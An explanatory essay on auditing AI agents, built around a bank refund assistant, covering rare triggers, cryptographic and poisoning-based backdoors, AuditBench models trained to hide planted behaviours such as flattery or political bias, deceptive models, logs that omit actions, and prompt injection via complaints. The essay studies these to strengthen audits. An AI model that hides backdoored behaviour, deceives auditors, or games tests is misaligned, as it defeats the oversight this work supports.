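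Her findings can also become outdated when the bank changes the product. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with no change to the model, so an update that improved the assistant's memory could make it much more capable without adding a tool. If the bank gave the assistant a shell, its skill at writing network-scanning programs would also start to matter. An auditor who had tested the underlying model could warn the bank beforehand.

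Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the vendor's filters, choose its tools and train it further. Anyone can do the same with openly published weights. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that safeguards on such models are easy to bypass, and that the models are only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The bank's auditor can probably leave theft of the weights to the vendor, since the bank doesn't hold them. An auditor of the vendor has to consider it, because the public product's refusals wouldn't stop someone who had the weights.

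## What no number of queries can settle

More time and better software would bring the auditor closer to what a skilled fraudster could find, but some questions about an agent would remain unanswered no matter how many queries she sent.

### Two assistants that no customer can tell apart

Two banks run assistants on the same model with the same system prompt. When a customer logs in, each assistant can only list transactions, and apologises if asked for a refund. When an employee logs in at the second bank, the software also loads `issue_refund`, a tool the first bank doesn't have.

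A customer who tests both assistants gets the same replies, after the same delays and with the same token counts. Models vary their wording at random, so "the same" means that each possible reply is as likely from one assistant as from the other. If she decides after fifty messages that there is no refund tool, she is right about the first bank and wrong about the second. More messages wouldn't help, just as they wouldn't with a tool reserved for business accounts.

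*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. If one system reproduces another's behaviour exactly, no test of behaviour can distinguish them, even if the tester adapts her questions to earlier answers or chooses them at random. Mahran also shows that an extra observer helps only when that observer can distinguish two cases that all the existing observers confuse. A hundred more customer accounts would therefore not help here, but one staff account could settle the question in a single session.

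This is close to a tautology, so the main doubt is whether real assistants ever match so exactly. Many probably don't. The second assistant might mention that a manager can issue refunds, or its system prompt might be a few tokens longer. But a tester who finds no such difference can't tell whether the assistants behave identically toward customers or she has missed a difference.

An auditor has reason to care about a tool that never loads for a customer, even if the customer, who only wants her fee back, does not. An employee could misuse the tool, a bug could load it in the wrong session, or text planted in a complaint could hijack the assistant when an employee opens the complaint.

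A third bank loads `issue_refund` for any customer who mentions a recent death in the family. After a thousand ordinary messages, this assistant may look just like the first bank's, but more queries could in principle hit the rare trigger and reveal the difference.

The tester may not know how long to keep looking for a hidden tool. Mathematicians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, using machines that have a fixed number of internal states and change state with each input. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every such machine if the number of states is unknown, although a great part of them can be identified. This is because a larger machine could match everything seen so far and then behave differently. Similarly, a tester who stopped after fifty messages would miss a tool that the assistant loaded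 only after the sixtieth.

### The arithmetic of a rare trigger

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how much testing can reveal about a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, called triggers. A random test input is a trigger with probability ε, and an input in real use is a trigger with probability δ, which may be much larger. The harm from a reply ranges from 0 to 1, and L is the difference in average harm between replies to triggers and replies to other inputs.

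Suppose one in 10,000 of the tester's messages to the third bank mentions a death, so ε is 0.0001. The bank also uses the assistant on its bereavement line, and one in ten of all its real chats mentions a death, so δ is 0.1. A fault makes the refund tool pay out wrongly every time, so L is 1.

The chance that m random queries all miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, as with the repeated runs described earlier. To find the trigger with probability 1 − η, the tester needs about

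m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. A thousand queries would find it with a probability of only 9.5%. She would need 10,000 to reach 63%, and about 30,000 to reach 95%.

Even these figures assume she notices the trigger when a query activates it. If the model uses the loaded tool only half the time, she needs about twice as many queries.

Srivastava also puts a lower limit on the tester's error when she estimates the risk in real use. For a passive tester, who draws her queries at random from a fixed source, the average error on at least one of two models, one safe and one unsafe, is at least:

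(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that she never hits the trigger. In that case, she has the same evidence about both models, but their true risks differ by at least δL, so her estimate can't be close to both. She will be wrong about which model she has at least half the time, and each time her estimate will be off by at least half the difference. Multiplying the two halves gives the quarter in the formula.

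In this example, the true risk is either 0 or 10%. After a thousand queries, the lower limit on the error is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000, it is about 0.12 points. Queries of this kind eventually work, but a thousand are too few to measure a serious risk well.

### What changes when the tester adapts

Few good testers choose questions at random. For an adaptive tester, who picks each query in light of earlier replies, Srivastava's limit is:

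(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers and a thousand queries, this comes to 0.0000225, or about 1 in 44,000. At 10,000 queries it reaches zero. An auditor would rarely mind a risk estimate that is off by 1 in 44,000.

The limit is so small because the proof scatters triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it. But real users then have the same chance on average, so the behaviour is as rare in use as in testing. Srivastava acknowledges this and explains that a large gap between ε and δ requires a secret, discussed below. The adaptive result is therefore much too weak to support the paper's summary, that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk from such models with this few queries.

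Both limits also describe worst cases. Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models have hidden triggers. The triggers in real agents usually have some meaning. For example, a bank might load a tool for bereaved customers because they need it, and a tester who worked through the reasons people contact a bank would probably think of a death in the family long before sending 30,000 messages.

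### Does seeing the weights remove the limit?

Srivastava contrasts these results with a white-box evaluator, who uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether a trigger is present. If the probe is right about triggers with probability α₁ and about other inputs with probability α₀, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to collect

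m = (18 / γ²r²) ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from testing. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, doesn't appear in the formula at all.

But this evaluator has samples from real use, which the other testers didn't have. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and she wants to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. By the formula, she needs about 1.5 million samples of each kind. She could instead ignore the weights, send real inputs to the model and average the harm in its replies. She would then need about 18,000 samples, by the standard inequality that Srivastava uses elsewhere in the paper.

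Both figures are sufficient numbers rather than minimums, so a better analysis might narrow the gap. The whole advantage in this comparison comes from the real inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that reading the weights beats querying. The white-box evaluator also has to know how accurate her probe is, which is hard to establish for a trigger nobody has found.

### Testing under realistic conditions

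A tester can raise ε by making her queries more like real ones. If one in ten of her messages mentioned a death, as on the bank's real lines, she would need about 30 queries for 95% confidence instead of 30,000.

OpenAI has tried to predict how often its own models will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones.

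The simulation's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. This is encouraging for an outside tester of a chatbot, but the researchers didn't test whether public chats work as well for agents that rely heavily on tools.

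For those agents, a second model simulated the results of tool calls. When this model had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only network services, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, none of which the bank's tester has, the figure was 11.6%.

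Simulated tools also leave permissions untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on testing customer-service agents before release, describes replacing any tool that changes records with a stand-in that returns made-up results. A bank could use this method to learn that its assistant requests a $90 refund, but not whether the real ledger would accept the request.

Even realistic tests can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. Its chance of appearing is again 9.5% by the formula above. Old conversations may also leave a new tool untested, since customers had no reason to ask for something the assistant couldn't do.

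Testers can sometimes forecast a behaviour they haven't yet seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, then tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow with more queries. In one example, it uses 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 100,000. This method could work for a refund rule that the model breaks slightly more often under pressure. It would give no warning of the staff-only tool, because every customer query has exactly zero chance of loading it.

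### Triggers with a secret key

Srivastava's last construction uses cryptography to make a behaviour common in use and almost impossible to find in testing. It assumes a function f that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying f to the second part gives the first. Whoever runs the real service holds the secret and can make every input a trigger, so δ is 1. If each part is 128 bits long, a tester's random guess succeeds with probability 2^−128. A tester making a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding a trigger.

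The tester must also be unable to compute f. Otherwise she could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and trigger the behaviour immediately.

A secure login works in much the same way. The bank's system signs a token that identifies an employee, and the software loads the staff tools only if the signature is valid. Customers can't forge that signature. The two banks in the thought experiment could differ only in this respect, without anybody hiding anything in the model.

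A dishonest supplier could hide the check inside the model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, a secret way to control the model's answers. It then sells applicants a service that changes a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves them.

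Goldwasser and colleagues' first result applies to any such classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which most cryptography relies on. The backdoored model checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it finds one. They prove that no efficient tester without the signing key can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, although such inputs exist. Seeing some of these inputs wouldn't help the tester make new ones.

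Someone who reads the model might notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it. She would then know the model has a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it.

Their second result covers testers who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering. This proof is much narrower, because it covers only networks with a single hidden layer and random features, and it assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard. Anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can also work out how to alter any other input.

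*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to a class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the backdoored models from models without a backdoor. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of different inputs with unusually similar outputs. The construction requires the first layer to be a random matrix that training never changes. Language models don't normally have such a layer, so the result doesn't show that anyone could hide a refund trigger this way. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 white-box constructions, where someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner.

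The black-box result is more relevant to agents. Its proof concerns classifiers, but a supplier could in principle add a similar check to a model that chooses tools, so that a signed message would make it request a refund. No number of queries would be likely to reveal the check.

### Defending without detecting

Later work has narrowed the threat. A supplier might plant a trigger by poisoning the training data with examples in which a secret pattern leads to bad behaviour. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor can't be cryptographically protected if it enters only through the labels on such examples. The model has to learn the secret rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by the same procedure.

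Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers, both sides were correct about half the time, no better than guessing.

That doesn't help the bank's customer, who has neither the weights nor any examples of the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover systems in which outside software checks for the trigger, as the software that loads staff tools does.

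The other reply does not require detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them. One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. She repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for x and y gains nothing, because the user never sends that pair.

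The method needs only queries, but it relies on the true answers following a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and decisions about whether a customer deserves a refund probably don't follow one. A similar but easier remedy for the bank is to have its ledger reject refunds over $50, which works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Practical and absolute limits

Agents with different permissions can also behave identically. At one bank, the ledger enforces the $50 limit. At another, the ledger would pay any amount, but the model follows an instruction to stay under $50. If some unusual conversation would make the model break that instruction, the tester faces only a practical limit, and a longer search might find that conversation. If no conversation would, customers can neither discover the missing check nor exploit it. The risk returns when the bank changes the model, because the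 new one might break the instruction.

| Question about the bank | Why queries fall short | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does a tool load for some rare kind of message? | Most queries miss the trigger | Practical: more queries help, and realistic ones help much more |
| Does a tool load only for staff? | Customers get identical replies either way | Absolute from customer accounts, but a staff account could remove it |
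| Does a secret key unlock an action? | Finding a valid input would mean breaking the cryptography | Absolute in practice without the key, though a lucky guess is possible |
| Does the ledger enforce the $50 limit? | A model that always obeys the limit gives the same results | Practical if some conversation makes the model slip, otherwise absolute |
| Will every possible request for $60 fail? | Nobody can send every possible message | Absolute for certainty, but random queries can put an upper limit on how often such requests succeed |

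## Whether an audit needs access to the inside

An auditor who can't settle a question with queries can leave it out of her report or ask the bank to show her more than the chat window. The case for asking has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An audit has to support claims about an agent's tools, its permissions and its behaviour in use.
2. Queries show what the agent does only in the situations, and from the accounts, that the auditor tests.
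3. Agents with different tools or permissions can behave identically in all of those.
4. Access to the inside would tell such agents apart.
5. An audit that relies on queries alone therefore can't support the claims.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Casper and colleagues, who wrote about AI systems in general and gave more practical reasons. A tester who can only send queries can't study a system's parts separately, which is why a refused refund is so hard to interpret. Her results also depend on which inputs she thinks of, and a developer who knows her questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning behind them.

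Casper and colleagues accept that queries can prove a fault exists by producing it, but say that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent.

### Maximums and averages

The claims in the first premise are of very different kinds, and for some of them queries are enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which helps separate them. Let f be the system and g(f) the amount by which it exceeds a limit, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The bank's $50 rule could mean either of these:

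g(f) = (largest refund the assistant would ever make) − $50

g(f) = (share of customers' requests for over $50 that succeed) − 1%

No number of refusals can prove that the assistant keeps the first rule. The second rule is about a rate, so the auditor can test it without seeing inside the bank. If she draws her requests at random from the kind customers really make, 299 refusals in a row would support the rule with 95% confidence.

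The result also depends on what the auditor presumes. If she presumes that the bank complies until she can show otherwise, the bank does best by disclosing as little as possible. If she presumes that it doesn't comply, the bank has to convince her, and it can't do that for the first rule with chat replies alone. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much inside access helps an auditor estimate averages. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's own model was large enough to use them. The gap depends only on the classifier's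 outputs, so they already contain the information the auditor needs. An audit of whether the assistant refunds personal and business customers equally often would probably be similar.

### The system that customers use

Cen and Alur accept that queries can miss things, but argue that an audit needs at least query access. Systems that share training data, a training procedure or a model design can still behave very differently, so evidence about any of those doesn't establish how the finished system behaves. Querying tests the system in use, much as a crash test tests a car. It also reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the test after the developer rebuilds the system.

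Live queries are worth including in every audit of an agent because they test how its parts work together. A refund, for example, depends on the model, the system prompt, the tools and the ledger. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss, although internal teams have the deepest technical access.

Cen and Alur go too far, however, when they write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system behaves in practice. A provider that recognises an auditor's probes can answer them differently. (They do list protection against manipulation as a subject for future work.)

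Cen's later paper with Goyal and Ho shows how hard this can be to catch. A dishonest developer answered some queries with its classifier's response to a different, carefully chosen input. The researchers trained detectors to find the false responses and scored them by how often they rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. Detectors that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of how many queries they had. Detectors that saw the raw score and all the internal layers averaged roughly 0.69. A chat reply contains far more information than a yes or no, so the bank's auditor might do better than chance. But she would still rely on the bank to give her the same assistant as everyone else.

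The third premise, that differently configured agents can behave identically, is the hardest to dispute, given the two banks in the thought experiment and the theorems behind it. The argument holds even if the auditor doesn't think such matches are common, as long as she can't rule one out.

### What the weights leave out

The fourth premise doesn't specify what "the inside" includes. The two banks in the thought experiment rent the same model, so an auditor would not learn from studying its weights which bank had the staff-only refund tool. The tool list and the permission rules are in each bank's configuration and code.

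In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), white-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which includes everything in black-box access, but outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor can therefore have complete access to a model without seeing any of the bank's settings.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, similarly distinguishes investigators who have the weights and training data from those who have the system prompts in force, the records of tool calls and the settings of the surrounding software. The second group typically consists of companies that deploy somebody else's model. The paper calls their access grey-box, but Casper and colleagues use that term for partial information about a model's workings. Because the term is used in both ways, an audit report should list what the auditor received instead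 of just labelling the access grey-box.

Some proposals increase both kinds of access together. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. That may suit tests of a model's dangerous capabilities. For the bank's assistant, the most useful combination is ordinary queries to the model and comprehensive information about everything around it, which none of the three levels offers.

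White-box access is more relevant to how the model is inclined to behave. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, she can only collect examples in which it doesn't. She would have much stronger evidence if she could show that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. But if she fails to find a distinction, that may only mean her tools are poor.

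### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much such tools help an investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one per copy. One model flattered every user, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training models either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of discreet replies, while a tougher one, called KTO, also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of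 planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and add to the target's system prompt, and in most setups it had one other method. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a second model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool sets, or 896 times per set.

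Three of the extra methods used only the target's inputs and outputs. The investigator could write the opening words of the target's reply, have the target write a user's message, or have it continue plain text with no chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once, and the investigator received all the results. The white-box methods translated the target's internal activity into words or topics, or altered that activity to push the target towards honesty or confession.

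| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three input-output methods, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded reply openings | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The white-box methods helped most on models trained on documents with the milder confession training, where their success rate averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the tougher training, they averaged three to four percentage points worse than chat. The hardest targets were models that had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training. The average success rate on those was 22.2%, and no method beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

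One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws came up. On one version of the model, an investigator using chat alone found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A white-box method that listed the topics active inside the model raised this to 8 of 16 by pointing the investigator towards AI policy. Scaffolded text continuation, which needs no access to the model's internals, found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

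These numbers measure what this investigator did with the methods, not everything the methods can reveal. It never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty made some targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false admissions. Haiku 4.5, the investigator, is a small model and old by late 2026, so a better one might get more from white-box access.

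The scoring is also generous. A run counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong, and since every target had a planted behaviour, the rates don't indicate how often the investigator would accuse an ordinary model. (The figures come from a rerun, after the researchers found and fixed an error in the training data for the tougher method.)

AuditBench is weak evidence that a chat window is enough for an audit. The most successful methods need no view of the model's internals, but they rely on editing the system prompt, writing the start of the assistant's reply or switching off the chat format, none of which the bank's customers can do. An auditor would need a much more open interface than the bank offers.

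The investigator also didn't have the training data, which can matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that failed could use only the model's public interface, while a team with the weights and training data succeeded. Only one team was limited in this way, so its failure could have been bad luck.

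### From planted behaviours to hidden tools

A planted behaviour is in the model's weights, so it is present in every user's session, and the right question can bring it out. A staff-only refund tool is in neither the weights nor the customer's session, so none of the methods in AuditBench could have found it there. The 58.0% figure therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a hidden tool.

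The results are more relevant if the assistant has `issue_refund` in its input but denies having it. The model has then processed the tool's definition, and its internal activity may contain signs of the tool or of the lie. Goyal and colleagues tested lie detectors on four language models instructed to deceive. With 3,000 example conversations, detectors limited to the text and word probabilities scored 0.90, and adding one internal layer raised this to 0.98. On kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, detectors with full access averaged only 0.67. An auditor would have to train her detector on lies very like the bank's, and it still couldn't reveal a tool the software never loaded.

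### When the documents are wrong

Outside-the-box access would distinguish the two banks if their documents were accurate. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and found at least one mismatch on 775 of 2,214 servers (35%). The share of individual tools with a mismatch may be much lower, since a single bad description was enough for a server to be counted. Still, an auditor who relied only on descriptions would often be wrong about at least one tool. Code and settings can also differ from what is running. In Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, both the prompts and the staff were wrong about internet access.

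The auditor therefore needs to test what she reads, and inside access gives her better tests. Suppose the bank's documents describe a ledger that rejects refunds over $50. She can ask the bank's engineers to call `issue_refund` for $60 on a test account, without going through the model. If the refund goes through, the limit exists only in the model's instructions. She might never learn this from chats alone.

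### The least access for each claim

The argument's conclusion is right about some claims and wrong about others, so an audit should start from the exact claim. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend settling four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor can find that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or can't decide it. If the evidence can't decide it, the auditor names the missing record.

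By this standard, the claim "Customers cannot trigger refunds" isn't ready for an audit because it doesn't specify, for example, which version of the assistant it covers or whether a refund counts if a clerk approves it. The table assumes that the bank has settled such points for its live assistant.

| Claim | Least access that would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "It has a refund tool" | Black-box, if credits follow the auditor's requests within seconds and similar fees she doesn't mention stay in place | The complete configuration, with no route to a refund |
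| "It has no other tools" | Outside-the-box: the settings and code that load tools for every kind of user and every sub-agent, with proof that this version is live | One action that no listed tool could perform |
| "Customers cannot trigger refunds" | Outside-the-box: the permission rules and code on every route to the ledger, plus direct tests with customers' permissions | One refund traced to a customer's request |
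| "The model is the one named" | Queries to the model's own interface and a trusted copy, for similar behaviour; hardware attestation, for the exact weights | A clear mismatch that prompts and settings can't explain |

Refuting a claim often takes much less access than supporting it. A customer could refute two of the four claims with one lucky message, although she might need the bank's records to prove what caused the result.

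None of the four requires white-box access. Even for the model's identity, having a copy of the weights doesn't prove that the bank's supplier is running them. White-box access would be more useful to an auditor if the bank claimed that its model would never break the $50 instruction under pressure.

### Signed tool manifests

A bank that won't open all its systems can still provide some of the missing evidence, such as a signed manifest. This is a list of what a tool can do, with a digital signature that exposes later changes. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches one for a file-handling server. It contains the tool's identity and version, its operations and their parameters, the permissions it requests, an expiry date and the publisher's signature.

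*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes software that turns each tool request into a manifest, checks it against policy and signs it, then verifies the signature and logs the result. An auditor can later confirm that a call was authorised without relying on the model's account.

A manifest can go out of date quickly. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) give an example in *SchemaCaps*. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a tool server, added an argument to its command-running tool that lets the agent choose which shell runs the command. All old calls still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell might not hold in another.

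A study of 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left all the old calls valid. Of these, 412 let the tool accept something new. Many were harmless, such as a new option for sorting results, but the researchers judged that at least 76 affected what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. Most of these serious changes came from a few servers, so the rates may not apply to MCP as a whole. None of the eight clients and scanners surveyed was known to ask for fresh approval when a tool began accepting new inputs, though the researchers couldn't determine this for two.

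Requiring approval after every change to a tool's inputs would have meant 1,197 requests. Ameur and colleagues' rule requires approval only if the new definition might accept an input the old one didn't, which cut the number to 645. An auditor could use such a rule to decide when to recheck her findings about a tool.

Checking a tool's definition cannot reveal a change in the code behind it. For example, the bank could stop `issue_refund` from checking a fee's age without changing the tool's name, parameters or signature.

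### Call logs and a second writer

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and its reasoning. With such a log, the bank's auditor could see every refund the assistant requested for any customer in March. But she wouldn't see everything the assistant could do, so even a perfect log wouldn't prove that customers can't trigger refunds.

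She also has to consider who wrote the log. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents, and in all of them only the software that runs the agent wrote the log. When the researchers altered some records, the best reader noticed only half of the changes.

Signing the log doesn't solve this. Yue Zhao and colleagues describe two histories with the same agent log. In one, the log is complete. In the other, the agent also took a forbidden action that its software didn't record. An auditor who relies only on the log must reach the same verdict on both, whatever rule she uses, so she can never safely conclude that nothing forbidden happened. Signatures protect existing entries but can't reveal one that was never written. The auditor is therefore in the same position as a customer comparing the two banks, even though she has access to the inside.

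A second record from a system the agent doesn't control can resolve the uncertainty. Yue Zhao and colleagues report an experiment from *Hearsay* in which cryptographically linking a log's entries exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

The bank's ledger already provides a second record of refunds, separate from the assistant's log, and the auditor can compare the two. A refund that appears only in the ledger may be one the log omitted, and one that appears only in the log may have failed or never happened. The ledger has to record which program requested each refund, because if clerks and the assistant share an account, an unmatched refund could have come from any of them.

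### Test accounts at several levels

The bank could also give the auditor test accounts for a personal customer, a business customer, a clerk and a manager. She would make the same requests from each and compare the results. The clerk's account could reveal the staff-only refund tool. This may be the easiest remedy, since the bank already creates such accounts for its staff and customers.

She would still need the bank's list of roles to know whether four accounts cover them all, and the permission settings to check that a test account matches a real one. Tools that load only for rare kinds of message could also stay hidden on every account.

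### Hardware attestation

The last remedy, a trusted execution environment, is for checking which model is running. It is a sealed area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's owner. The hardware can measure what it has loaded and sign the result with a key from the manufacturer. If the model's vendor published the expected measurement for its weights, the auditor could check that the bank's reseller was running those exact weights without seeing them.

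*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* notes that recent NVIDIA chips can do this with little loss of speed, and that the user must then trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself inside such hardware, so that a company could later prove that the model in use was the one that passed. Its prototype ran on ordinary processors, which made it slow and expensive, and it could handle only a quantised model. The paper estimates that suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times.

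In other schemes, the provider signs each request and reply. *AEX* (2026) describes a scheme that can expose a middleman who rewrites messages, but the scheme doesn't prove which weights produced a reply or that nobody added a hidden prompt.

The bank could also put the software around the model inside the sealed area, along with the system prompt and tool definitions. The auditor would then know that the running version was the one she had reviewed, which neither documents nor queries can establish on their own. But as *AI Identity* (2026) points out, such hardware runs whatever code it receives. If the reviewed version lets a customer split a $90 refund into two of $45, the hardware will still attest to that version.

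## What access auditors get and what the law allows

The bank's auditor may know exactly which records would settle a claim, but she usually can't make the bank show them to her. Evaluators of the leading AI developers have a similar problem, because the developers mostly decide what to share. These developers shared much more in 2026 than before, but the access usually covers a model and the company that built it, not the tools a bank later connects to the model.

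### Testing the finished model

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. These evaluators can still get more access than customers do. When the nonprofit METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, which no ordinary customer can arrange.

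Apollo Research considers such tests insufficient because a model can do serious damage inside the company before release and may detect that it is being tested. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it could benefit from this argument. But the point about procedures clearly applies to the bank, where the ledger matters as much as the model.

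### Reading the company's documents

Some evaluators review a developer's safety case instead of running tests. In a 2025 pilot, METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, a critical review by an internal team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. When METR later reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, the company provided five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

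This helps readers who will never see the redacted passages. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. The bank could similarly publish a short account of its refund controls and let an auditor check it against the full version.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much closer access to Anthropic when it assessed how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that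 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

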